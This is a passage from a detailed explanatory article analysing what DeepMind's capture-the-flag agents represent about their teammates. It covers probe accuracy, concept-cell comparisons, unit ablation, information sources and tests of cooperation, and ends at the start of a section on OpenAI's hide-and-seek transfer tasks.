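The useless rule passes and the informative one fails. A decision tree would not even use the informative rule. The event is true at only 38% of the moments when the unit is high, so the majority answer on that side is "no" as well. The tree would answer "no" everywhere, score 98% and qualify its unit as selective. (This follows from the standard way of fitting such trees; Jaderberg and colleagues do not discuss it.)

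Balanced accuracy would show that a constant "no" is uninformative, but it would not establish the "only if" half of the claim. The unit in the example scores 93.5% on this measure, yet the fact is false 62% of the time when the unit is high. Supporting "if and only if" requires two figures: how often the unit is high when the fact is true, and how often the fact is true when the unit is high.

The paper's text gives no base rates for the selective units, so readers cannot work out how hard the pass mark was to reach for each fact. However, the paper also plots each unit's activity in different situations. These plots are more informative than the pass mark because the spread of activity within a situation does not depend on how common the situation is.

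The teammate probably held the flag often enough for the teammate unit's accuracy to be informative. In the tournament with human players, a pair of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. If the teammate made eight captures and carried the flag for five seconds each time, it held the flag for 40 seconds, or 13% of the game. A constant "no" would then score 87% and fail. A unit that passed could miss at most 13,500 of the 60,000 carrying steps, so it would detect at least 77.5% of them. This is a rough estimate, and games against Bot 3 may have gone differently.

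The training history also supports this. A tree can always match the constant "no" by giving that answer on both sides. So if no unit passed at 45,000 games, the constant "no" must have failed too, and the teammate must have held the flag on more than 3% of steps even then. This assumes that the researchers used the same games and pass mark at that stage, which they do not say.

The opponent unit is more doubtful. On indoor maps, FTW agents with their normal tagging accuracy won essentially all their games against Bot 3. Such weak opponents may rarely have held a flag for long, and if they held it for less than nine seconds per game, a unit that always signaled "no" would pass the test.

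As with the probes, a correlated fact could also stand in for the real one. A unit that signalled "the opponents' flag is away and I don't have it" would be wrong about the teammate only while that flag was stray, so it would pass if this happened on less than 3% of steps. (This, too, is an inference from the rules.)

### The comparison with concept cells

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the teammate unit as reminiscent of concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing in whatever form it appears. Researchers find these cells in epilepsy patients who have electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to help doctors locate the source of their seizures. In the usual procedure, described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), a patient sees about 100 pictures, six times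 each, while researchers look for neurons that respond to particular ones. In later sessions, these neurons tended to respond to different pictures of the same person, to the written name and to the name in a synthetic voice.

This invariance requirement is hard to meet. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, and some of these units mixed the signals of several neurons. Of the 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of those also responded to the corresponding written name. The researchers reserved the term "concept cell" for these 86.

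A comparable test of the FTW agent would separate the ways it can learn that its teammate has the flag, which include seeing the teammate carry it, seeing only the on-screen display, and having seen either some time ago. The unit did have to work on many game maps, which is a kind of invariance, but Jaderberg and colleagues do not report its accuracy for each of these cues. Their maps of the pixels that affect selective units, discussed in the next section, address the question only indirectly.

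Niediek and colleagues asked patients to recall a story built from their chosen pictures. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while the patient was recalling the cell's preferred item, before its picture appeared on the screen. To test for something similar in the FTW agent, an experimenter would have to remove both the teammate and the flag display from the image and see whether the unit stayed active.

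A concept cell often responds to a particular individual, such as a relative or a celebrity, while the FTW agent's unit responds to a role and a situation, whichever member of the population is the teammate. There is no evidence that the unit distinguishes one teammate from another.

Concept cells do not meet the "if and only if" standard either. The best-known example responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond to pictures of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. An experimenter can show a patient only a small sample of the people the patient knows, so it is hard to show that a cell responds to only one of them. With an artificial agent, researchers can record every unit at every step of as many games as they like.

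### Do selective units matter to the network?

Jaderberg and colleagues report no test in which they switched off one of these units. The paper therefore shows that the units carried information about who held a flag, but not that the agent's play depended on them. Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, who both worked on the paper, were also involved in experiments that switched off units in image classifiers. Those results give some reason to doubt that the agent's play depended on the flag units.

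Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and *μ*₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then held each unit at zero (ablation) and measured how much this hurt performance.

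In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although early layers accounted for most of this. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters here because "my teammate holds the flag" is a feature that may help the agent choose its actions, not one of its outputs.

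In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 types of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

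The largest drop among 365 classes will look sizeable partly by chance, so it needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and this damaged particular classes less than removing actual units did. Still, selectivity was an unreliable guide to importance. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) puts the strength of the correlation between selectivity and the largest class-specific drop at about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

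In capture the flag, removing the teammate unit might barely change how often the agent wins but badly affect what it does when its teammate has the flag. An experimenter who looked only at the win rate could miss the second effect.

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance when other units carry the same information and make up for its loss. To avoid this problem, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, discouraged or encouraged selective units from the start of training by adding the network's average selectivity, with an adjustable weight, to the quantity that training minimises. Encouraging selectivity made every network perform worse. Discouraging it in one network cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2 points of accuracy.

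These networks evidently did not need highly selective units to work well. The FTW agent may not have needed them either, since it had information about its teammate before any single unit carried it. But Leavitt and Morcos note that their results cover only image classifiers, and a network that can work well without selective units may still use them once it has them.

Evidence from recurrent networks, which are closer to the FTW agent's case, is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos discuss the well-known "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text-predicting LSTM that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A later study that removed this unit found ambiguous effects on performance. Another study of language networks found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

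The effect of removing a unit may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units from image classifiers did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The FTW agent's teammate unit appeared well into training, so it would be best to repeat any ablation at several stages.

Recent work on language models shows that the effect of removing units depends heavily on which ones are tested. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) ranks neurons by how sensitive they are to changes in the input, then masks the top-ranked ones to find a small set whose removal severely impairs the model. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) finds that a typical neuron's effect is too small to measure. The median effect of removing one was 0.000024, below the 0.0001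 produced by disturbances the size of rounding errors. Neuron rankings from two halves of the data were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.059.

The two results are compatible, since a few neurons can be critical while most have no measurable effect alone. Neither method chooses neurons by whether they signal a recognisable fact, so neither result predicts how removing the teammate unit would affect the FTW agent. The agent's network is also far smaller than a language model, which makes it more plausible that one unit could matter.

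*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that setting a neuron to zero can harm performance for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function, because zero may lie outside its normal range. The paper's alternative is to substitute the neuron's value from another run. For the FTW agent, an experimenter could wait until the teammate had the flag, then overwrite the unit at every step with values recorded when the flag was at its base. If the agent used the signal, its movements or its choice of opponents to tag should change.

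## Capture the flag: how the agent could tell what its teammate was doing

Jaderberg and colleagues do not establish how a unit in the agent's network came to signal that its teammate held the flag. The agent may have followed its teammate's progress through the maze, or the unit may have copied an icon in the corner of the screen, which would be much less impressive. The paper's equations and the game's source code narrow down the possibilities.

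Fresh information about other players can enter the recurrent state only through the picture or the previous reward, since the remaining inputs are the agent's own last action and numbers left over from earlier steps. The picture has two parts, the view of the game world and the status display on top of it. Memory can keep a fact from any of these sources after the evidence has gone. (This is an inference from the published equations.)

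### Seeing the teammate

The agent's image has slightly less than one pixel per degree of view, so a distant teammate covers only a few pixels. Some indirect evidence suggests that this hampered the agents. Human players made 17% of their tags from more than 5 map units away, compared with 0.5% for agents, and Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the humans' finer image and controls may be the reason. If the coarse image made distant opponents hard to tag, it may also have made it hard to see what a distant teammate was carrying, but coarse steering alone could explain why agents made so few distant tags.

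When the teammate is out of view, the agent can rely on memory, but memory goes out of date. If an opponent tags the teammate round the corner, the agent's view of the maze doesn't change. An agent with only sight and memory would therefore probably not develop a unit that is right at more than 97% of steps, unless the teammate usually stayed in view or rarely lost the flag.

### What the display shows

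According to Jaderberg and colleagues, players "can see their team, shield, and flag status on screen". "Flag status" could mean the state of both flags or only whether the player is carrying one. Quake III Arena's standard code displays both.

The server's part of that code is in *g_team.c*, which the Debian operating system distributes with the game. In capture the flag, the server sends every player one character for each flag, indicating whether it is at base, taken or dropped. *BASEQ3 Runthrough, Client-side*, a guide to the code on the player's side, describes how the game stores these values. The drawing code, in Debian's *cg_draw.c*, uses each value to select one of three pictures and draws the two selected pictures above the team scores at the lower right. Neither the message nor the picture shows who is carrying a flag.

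The display also has a status bar, which shows a flag icon when the player is carrying a flag. An optional team overlay lists each teammate's name, location, health, armour and weapon, with an icon for any flag they are carrying. With the overlay on, the agent could read this information from the screen instead of inferring it. Jaderberg and colleagues do not mention the overlay, so it was probably off.

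The overlay might not have helped the agent much anyway. At Quake's standard sizes, the overlay's icons are 8 units square on a 640-by-480 screen, or about 1 pixel wide and 1.4 pixels high in the agent's image. The flag-status pictures would also be small, about 5 pixels wide and 4 high, but they would always be in the same place.

The standard Quake code is strong but not conclusive evidence of what the agents saw, because DeepMind ran the games on its own research platform. The platform's documentation, Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab*, describes "extensive modifications and additions" to the Quake code.

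The display alone could explain the opponent unit. DeepMind says the unit activates when the agent's flag "is taken", which matches one of the three display values. Only opponents can carry the agent's flag, so a single picture shows whether an opponent has it.

### Working it out by elimination

The teammate's case takes one more step. The opponents cannot carry their own flag either, so in a two-against-two game it has just two possible carriers, the agent and its teammate. (This argument follows from the rules; Jaderberg and colleagues do not make it.)

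| Opponents' flag on the display | Is the agent carrying it? | Is the teammate carrying it? |
|---|---|---|
| At base | no | no |
| Dropped | no | no |
| Taken | yes | no |
| Taken | no | yes |

The agent can tell whether it is carrying the flag because a carrier has recently touched the flag and received a reward for doing so. The status bar may also show it.

Let *k* be 1 when the opponents' flag is taken and *m* be 1 when the agent is carrying it, with both 0 otherwise. Then

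teammate holds the flag = *k* − *m*

The subtraction works because *m* can be 1 only when *k* is. A linear probe can do this subtraction itself, since it computes a weighted sum. It could therefore get a perfect score on the teammate question even if the network stored *k* and *m* separately and never combined them. The selective unit is better evidence that the network combined them, because a threshold on a single number can't do the subtraction. If the unit's signal came from *k* and *m*, the network did it.

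This may be part of the reason why the signal moved from many units to one during training. Early on, the network might have stored *k* and *m* in different places, so that the subtraction happened only in the probe. (That is speculation from the equation above, and the paper does not test it.)

Finding *k* also takes some computation, because agents played for the red team in some games and the blue team in others, while the standard code draws the red and blue pictures in fixed places. To pick out the opponents' flag, the network has to combine the pictures with the agent's team colour. But none of this requires any information about the teammate as a player. An agent could correctly register every time its teammate had the flag without looking at the teammate all game or knowing where it was.

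### The reward as a second source

The FTW agent's network never receives the game events, but it does receive the reward for each event one step later. The table lists the 13 events with their starting values for the FTW agent and their values under Quake's standard points, which the self-play baseline used. The random number *ε* was between 0.1 and 10 and varied between agents.

| Event | FTW agent, at the start | Baseline |
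|---|---|---|
| I capture the flag | +*ε* | 6 |
| My teammate captures the flag | +*ε* | 5 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | +*ε* | 2 |
| I pick up the flag; I return the flag; I tag an opponent without the flag | +*ε* each | 1 each |
| My teammate picks up the flag; my teammate returns the flag | +*ε* each | 0 |
| An opponent tags me while I have the flag; an opponent tags me while I don't | −*ε* each | 0 |
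| Opponents capture, pick up or return the flag | −*ε* each | 0 |

When its teammate picks up the flag, the FTW agent receives a positive number at the next step, even if the teammate is at the far end of the map. The baseline receives 0, as it does when nothing happens. The two agents' inputs differ in the same way when an opponent picks up the agent's flag. These two events begin the two situations that the FTW agent's flag units signal, so the reward input might partly explain why the baseline had only two selective units while the FTW agent had four. This is an inference from the published values and equations, and Jaderberg and colleagues do not claim it.

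Population-level training later adjusted the FTW agent's values. At each adjustment, a value had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, which cannot make it zero or reverse its sign. The agent therefore received some reward for every pickup by its teammate throughout training, although the amount could become very small.

The argument has several weaknesses. Eight of the events begin with the same positive reward, so at first the agent can't tell from the reward alone which of them has happened. The values separate slowly. Even an agent that tried new values as often as the rules allow, once every 1,000 games, would on average have changed each one about twice by 45,000 games and ten times by 200,000. The agent can rule out the five events that involve its own actions, but it still has to tell a teammate's pickup from a teammate's capture or return. The display shows which of these happened,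 so an agent that can read it doesn't need the reward to tell them apart.

The reward also lasts only one step. If the teammate carries the flag for five seconds, or 75 steps, the network has to retain that information for the other 74. The list has no event for an opponent tagging the teammate. An agent that relied on reward would detect the start of a carry and a successful capture, but it would not detect a failed carry until somebody returned the flag or picked it up again.

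The two agents also differ in architecture and training partners. The paper includes two more closely matched agents, both trained in a population and built with a single recurrent core. One was trained on Quake's points and the other on learned rewards. Counting the selective units in each would come close to isolating the effect of the rewards.

Even that comparison would leave an ambiguity, because an agent rewarded for its teammate's pickups has a reason to learn what leads to them, whether or not it also receives the reward as input.

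### Which pixels affect the opponent unit

Jaderberg and colleagues also used saliency analysis, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects some quantity in the network. For the pixel at position *i*, *j*, the sensitivity is

*S*ᵢⱼ = ‖∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢⱼ‖₁

where *f* is, for example, the activity of one unit and *x*ᵢⱼ is the pixel's colour. A high value means that a tiny change in that pixel would noticeably change the unit's activity. The researchers applied this to the agent's actions, to its estimate of future reward and to the four selective units.

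One example follows the unit that signals whether an opponent is holding a flag. At time *t*, the unit is most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. At *t* + 2, it is sensitive to both opponents. At *t* + 4, somebody has tagged the carrier, the flag is back at its base, and the unit is sensitive to the on-screen information instead. If these times are agent steps, the sequence takes about a quarter of a second.

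This is the paper's most direct evidence about where a selective unit gets its information, and it suggests that the unit uses both sight and the display. It also supports the reading that the display showed the state of both flags, since an icon showing only whether the agent itself was carrying a flag would do little to help it tell what its teammate was doing.

However, one chosen situation cannot show how often the unit relies on each source, and this one concerns the opponents rather than the teammate. Saliency also measures only the influence of the current picture, not that of earlier pictures or rewards.

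Low sensitivity can mislead as well. Suppose a unit's activity is tanh(2*a* + 2*b*), where *a* is 1 if a flag carrier is in view and *b* is 1 if the display shows "taken". With one cue present, the activity is 0.96 and the sensitivity to either cue is 0.14. With both present, the activity rises to 0.999 but the sensitivity falls to 0.003. A saliency map would therefore show the cues as least important when both are present, which is when the unit responds most strongly.

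### "Never explicitly trained"

As Jaderberg and colleagues stress, the agents were "never explicitly trained to model this knowledge", but parts of the training came close to doing so.

One of these is the reward-prediction task, in which the agent had to predict upcoming reward from sequences of three observations, covering about a fifth of a second. Most moments in a game bring no reward, so the researchers kept 800 sequences that led to a reward and 800 that did not, and drew half of each training batch from each group. For the FTW agent, a teammate's pickups, returns and captures all counted as rewards, so the task favoured visual features that reveal when a teammate is about to do one of these things.

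Every agent had this task, but the correct answers differed. When a teammate was about to pick up the flag, the correct prediction was a positive reward for the FTW agent and zero for the baseline. This is another way the learned rewards could have led to the FTW agent's additional selective units, though this is again an inference from the published values.

The reward-prediction task probably shaped the agent's vision more than its memory. Jaderberg and colleagues compute the agent's actions, value estimate and pixel-control outputs from an internal variable produced by its recurrent cores, but they do not list reward prediction among these outputs.

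The value estimate is a prediction of total future reward, with each further step of delay reducing a reward's weight by 1%. Suppose the teammate has the flag and will capture it in five seconds. Under Quake's points, the capture is worth 5 × 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 2.4 now. An agent that cannot tell whether its teammate has the flag will make large errors in this estimate, and training reduces those errors. Even the baseline therefore had a reason to register a teammate's carry. (This follows from the training objective; the paper does not discuss it.)

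DeepMind also states in its public account that the agents are "never told anything about the rules". The agents had to discover how the game works, but the researchers selected the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad, so a teammate picking up the flag counted as good from the first game onwards.

### Telling the sources apart

The simplest check is an observation-only baseline. An experimenter would fit the same probes to the current image, or to the condensed picture before it reaches the recurrent cores, and compare the scores with those of the original probes. If a probe on the current image scored as well as the original on a question about the teammate, the agent's memory would add nothing for that question. For raw pixels, red-team and blue-team games would need separate probes, because a weighted sum cannot switch between the two flag pictures according to the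 agent's team.

Another option is to score the probes only when the teammate is out of view. DeepMind already had the labels for this, since its separate analysis of behaviour recorded whether the teammate was visible at every step. But this check doesn't isolate memory, because the flag display still works when the teammate is behind a wall.

The experimenter would therefore have to hide the display too. At the standard sizes, the two flag pictures cover about 44 of the image's 7,056 pixels. It would be better to replace the picture with a false one, such as "at base" while the teammate is carrying the flag, than to blank it out, because the agent never saw a blank patch there in training. If the unit then switched off, the experimenter could conclude that the display was its main source of information.

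The reward input is just as easy to manipulate. Setting it to zero in a trained agent removes the information but leaves the incentives from training in place. The experimenter could also feed in the reward for a teammate's pickup when no pickup had happened, and see whether the teammate unit activated.

Combining these changes would separate most of the possibilities:

| Teammate | Display | Reward input | Likely source if the unit is still right |
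|---|---|---|---|
| In view | hidden | zero | sight |
| Long out of view | normal | zero | the display, by elimination |
| Long out of view | hidden | normal | reward, kept in memory |
| Long out of view | hidden | zero | something seen earlier, or another clue in the scene |

The last row is the most interesting for what the agent knew about other players, but it has another possible explanation. An agent in the opponents' base can see that their flag is missing, and this alone makes it more likely that the teammate has it.

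Recorded games could provide some evidence of what the teammate unit relies on, without any changes to the agent. When an opponent tags a flag-carrying teammate who is out of view, the display changes to "dropped" but the agent receives no reward. If the unit switches off promptly at such moments, it cannot be relying only on reward and memory.

A harder test would be whether a probe can predict which teammate has the flag in larger teams. Jaderberg and colleagues evaluated their agents in teams of one to four players. With two or more teammates, the standard flag pictures and the reward reveal at most that some teammate has the flag. If a probe could predict which one, the agent had probably seen the carrier. However, an agent that trained only in pairs may never have learned to tell two teammates apart, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

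## Capture the flag: behaviour towards teammates during training

If FTW agents used the information they had stored about their teammates, their behaviour should reflect it. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test this directly, but they collected three kinds of evidence about cooperation. They sorted the agents' play into recurring behaviours, had pairs of agents fetch flags with no opponents on the map, and put agents in teams with people.

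### Sorting play into 32 behaviours

For each agent in the analysis, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which a pair of that agent played a pair of Bot 3. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps, so a five-minute game gives 150 clips per player. At every step, 56 yes-or-no features described the situation from the agent's side. They covered:

- whether the other players, the bases and the flags were near or far
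- which room the agent was in and which players it could see
- who held each flag
- whether the agent, its teammate or an opponent had just picked up, dropped, returned or captured a flag
- whether the agent had tagged somebody, been tagged or was waiting to respawn

These 56 features are separate from the 40 questions of the probing study. They came from the game engine, and the sorting never used the network's recurrent state. A clip can therefore record that the teammate was nearby even if the agent could not have known.

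Each clip consists of 30 × 56 = 1,680 values. A variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress data and then reconstruct it, reduced them to 128 numbers. In its standard form, training minimises

*L* = −E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] + *D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

Here *x* is the clip and *z* is its compressed version. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second keeps the compressed versions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which makes them less likely to be isolated from one another. The researchers then fitted a mixture of 32 bell-shaped clusters to 400,000 compressed clips and treated each cluster as a behaviour.

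The algorithm found the clusters, but people named them. None of the 56 features records which way the agent was moving or why. Two players running to the same flag by the same corridor could look much like one player following the other, so "teammate following" may include some coincidences. (This is an inference from the list of features.)

### Teammate following came and went

Early in the 450,000 training games, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear ("opponent base camping"). Midway through, they very often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped. Towards the end, they defended their home base more, in line with the larger penalty their internal rewards by then gave for captures by the opponents.

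According to Jaderberg and colleagues, agents followed their teammates less as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is plausible because two players in the same corridor can do little more than one, except protect a flag carrier, and nobody guards their own flag while both are away.

The timing of the following behaviour fits only loosely with the probing results. The teammate's situation was among the later facts to become decodable, and the single unit for "my teammate holds the flag" appeared at around 200,000 games, also roughly midway through training. Agents later followed their teammates less, but nothing in the paper suggests that they lost the information about the teammate. If they kept using it, they must have used it for something other than following.

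Following a teammate is also the behaviour that needs the least memory. An agent can do it by keeping a moving figure in the middle of the picture, whereas remembering where a teammate went would help it divide the work with one in another part of the maze. So although following is the behaviour most obviously directed at a teammate, it is weak evidence of stored knowledge, and its disappearance is no evidence that such knowledge was lost.

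Jaderberg and colleagues also compared whole profiles of behaviour, meaning the share of time that a player spent in each of the 32 clusters. For two profiles *p* and *q*, the Hellinger distance is

*H* = √(½ Σₖ (√*p*ₖ − √*q*ₖ)²)

The distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no behaviour in common. The human players' profile was closest to the FTW agent's after 200,000 games of training, so further training moved the agents away from the human style of play.

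Opponent base camping is a better candidate for behaviour that depends on a teammate. Max Jaderberg argued in The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) that an agent's waiting there "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates". The wait is indeed useful only if somebody else brings the missing flag home or lets it return to base. But an agent can rely on a teammate in this sense without representing one, just as a commuter can rely on a train driver without thinking about the driver.

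### Fetching flags without opponents

The fetch test measures cooperation between two players separately from fighting, by removing the opponents from capture the flag. It uses indoor maps of 17 by 17 cells that the agents had not seen before. Jaderberg and colleagues ran 10,000 matches with teams of two copies of the same agent. The times in the table are 300 seconds divided by the score.

| Agent | Flags per match | Seconds per flag |
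|---|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 | 33 |
| Scripted bots | 14 | 21 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 | 21 |
| FTW without two-timescale memory | 23 | 13 |
| FTW | 37 | 8 |
| FTW without two-timescale memory, trained on fetch | 30 | 10 |
| FTW, trained on fetch | 44 | 7 |

Agents scored higher with population training, with learned rewards and with the two-timescale memory. The memory added 14 flags whether the agents had trained on the full game or on fetch. Jaderberg and colleagues say that the full FTW agent learned a coordination strategy that the reduced versions did not.

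Coordination can double the rate at which two players capture flags. As soon as a team captures the opponents' flag, a new one appears at the opponents' base. If the trip between the bases takes *T* seconds, a lone player captures a flag every 2*T* seconds, out and back, and two players who run everywhere together do no better. If one player instead waits at the opponents' base while the other carries the flag home, the waiting player can pick up the new flag as soon as it appears, and the pair captures a flag every *T* seconds.

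Sharing the work can therefore double the score at most. The FTW agent scored four times as many flags as the self-play agent, so it must also have found its way around the maze better. Its lead over the version without two-timescale memory was a factor of only 1.6, which coordination alone could account for. It may be relevant that the researchers observed opponent base camping only in agents with that memory. But better navigation could also account for the whole difference, since the FTW agent's external memory mostly recalled the entrances to the two bases once it had found them. (The calculation follows from the rules; the paper does not make it.)

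Even perfect coordination in fetch would not require knowledge of the teammate. Suppose each agent runs to the opponents' base, takes the flag home if it is there, and waits if it isn't. When two agents follow this routine, one takes the flag and the other finds the stand empty and waits. The flag reappears when the first agent captures it, the second agent takes it, and the first gets back to the opponents' base as the second is scoring. The two then alternate perfectly, though neither has any record of where the other is or even that there is another player.

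The scripted bots show that having information about a teammate does not guarantee good teamwork. They had access to the complete game state, including their teammate's position, and still scored only 14.

Jaderberg and colleagues report only two-player scores for fetch. A single-player version would have been a useful comparison. If one FTW agent captured about 18 flags alone, 37 for a pair would mean that the two shared the work almost perfectly. If it captured 30 alone, the second player would have added little.

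### Playing with people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in the human tournament. After two practice games against bots, each played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, some human and some artificial. They did not know which players were human, and they could not communicate with each other.

Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and such mixed teams had a win probability of 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. However, their own rating system predicts much the same result without any cooperation. It treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, so that

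*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference between the two teams' totals. A mixed team differs from a pair of agents by one substitution of a human for an agent. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, which corresponds to a *d* of about −511. A human pair differs by two such substitutions, so its odds would be 1 to 361, or a chance of about 0.3%. In a small tournament, that would probably look like "never". A strong individual improves any team, and the 5% figure does not show that the agents contributed anything beyond that. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

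The same caution applies to Lu's (2019) report in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* that mixed pairs outperformed pairs of humans. Lu also describes an early failure that shows how little can be learned about each member from a team's results. When agents trained in fixed pairs, one could become "a freeloader" and sit in a corner while its partner did the work. To prevent this, DeepMind paired the agents at random.

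In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Most of the teammates they preferred were machines, according to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*. One explanation is that people like to win. In a later study, DeepMind gave agents a 267-millisecond delay to match human reaction times. These agents made about as many tags as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, which a partner might well see as helpful.

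Winning may not be the whole explanation. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants worked with some of five artificial partners that adapted to human actions in different ways and to different degrees. They preferred the more considerate partners to those that only maximised performance. The task was different, but the result suggests that ratings can reflect how a partner behaves as well as how much it scores. Ratings still do not show why a partner behaves that way, because an agent that stays out of its teammate's way by habit may seem just as considerate as one that tracks where the teammate is going.

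### From good cooperation to tracking a teammate

Probes can decode facts about the teammate from the agent's state, and the agent cooperates well, but neither the probes nor the scores establish that it cooperates well *because* it tracks its teammate. That would also require evidence that the decodable information changes what the agent does and that the team would do worse without it.

Suppose an agent follows the fetch routine, while its recurrent state also encodes that its teammate has the flag, because this helps it estimate future reward. A probe would decode this information and the pair would score well, but the information would not affect where the agent goes.

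Spreading out is especially easy to mistake for coordination. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) trained agents in two-against-two football and measured how often teammates were more than 5 metres apart. Being apart more often was not associated with better passing. In capture the flag, a habit of returning to the opponents' base after every capture could also keep teammates apart without any coordination.

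Some evidence suggests that FTW agents had such habits. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers could consistently beat the agents by learning their preferred routes and avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. Fixed routes would not rule out tracking, though, because an agent could always take the same path to a base and still choose which base to visit based on what its teammate was doing.

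The agent may also be reacting to the flag display on the screen, turning back to defend whenever the display implies that its teammate has the flag. It would then be using information about its teammate, but it would not need to know where the teammate is.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech raised a related objection in The New York Times. He said the agents were not really collaborating, because they only responded to what was happening in the game and did not exchange messages. Requiring messages seems too strict, since the humans in DeepMind's tournament could not communicate either, and it would be odd to conclude that none of them collaborated. His other point is harder to dismiss, because none of the results above rules out that the agents were only responding to the game.

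One behaviour in the same article could provide better evidence. Agents reportedly learned to race to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture the flag. The flag display shows that the flag is taken but not how close the carrier is to home. If, with the same display and their own position unchanged, agents set off later when an unseen teammate had further to go, they would probably be using an estimate of the teammate's progress. The comparison should also hold the time since the pickup fixed, because agents might be able to estimate progress from that alone. The article gives no measurements, but DeepMind's recorded games would have been a good place to look for this pattern.

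Another option is to change the partner, for example to one that stands still all game. An agent that tracked its teammate should then start doing both jobs, while one with a fixed routine would carry on as usual. Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind told the newspaper that the agents could adapt to teammates of any skill. Establishing this would require evidence that an agent's behaviour changes with its partner. Good results with many different partners are not enough, because a sound fixed routine might work with nearly anyone.

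Researchers can also change what the agent observes. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, did this with DeepMind agents that played two-against-two football. They replaced the observed position of another player or the ball and measured how far the agent's choice of action shifted. For an agent with a fixed list of actions *a*, one measure of the shift is

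*D* = Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) log [π(*a* | *x*) / π(*a* | *x*′)]

where π gives the probability of each action, *x* is the original observation and *x*′ is the same observation with the teammate moved. If the agent would turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and moving the teammate makes the two equally likely, *D* is 0.19. If the teammate's position makes no difference, *D* is 0.

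A football agent receives its teammate's position as numbers, which an experimenter can easily replace. The FTW agent receives a picture, so the experimenter would have to render it again with the teammate somewhere else. That would test how the agent responds to a teammate it can see. To test memory, the experimenter could show the agent two histories that end in the same picture, with the teammate turning left a few seconds earlier in one and right in the other. If the agent acted differently after the two histories, it would be using something it had stored about the teammate. Changing the recurrent state itself would show more directly whether the decoded signal caused the difference in behaviour.

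## Hide-and-seek: the five transfer tasks

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of strategy, as each team learned to counter what the other had been doing:

1. Running and chasing: hiders run away and seekers pursue them.
2. Shelter building: hiders block doorways or wall themselves in with boxes.
3. Ramp use: seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in.
4. Ramp defence: hiders move the ramps out of the way and lock them before building.
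5. Box surfing: seekers climb a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter.
6. Surf defence: hiders lock the boxes too, so that seekers cannot ride them.

A hider that builds a good shelter may have learned a general way of handling boxes, or only a routine that works in this game. Baker and colleagues used five transfer tasks to test how much of the agents' learning was useful elsewhere.

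### Why reward was not enough

Reward can stay flat while both teams improve. Rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill partly solve this problem by comparing each version of an agent with earlier ones. If a new version rates 100 Elo points above an old one, it should win about 64% of the games between them. But OpenAI points out that a rating does not show whether the agent has adapted in a new way or improved at something it could already do.

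Statistics about the environment can be ambiguous too. For example, the total distance boxes move is the same whether a hider drags a box two metres into a doorway or two metres out of it. Researchers would also have to design new statistics for every new environment, which OpenAI expected to become difficult and costly.

OpenAI instead tested the agents for particular abilities they might have acquired. The tasks use the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek, but none involves another agent.

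### Two baselines and a handful of runs

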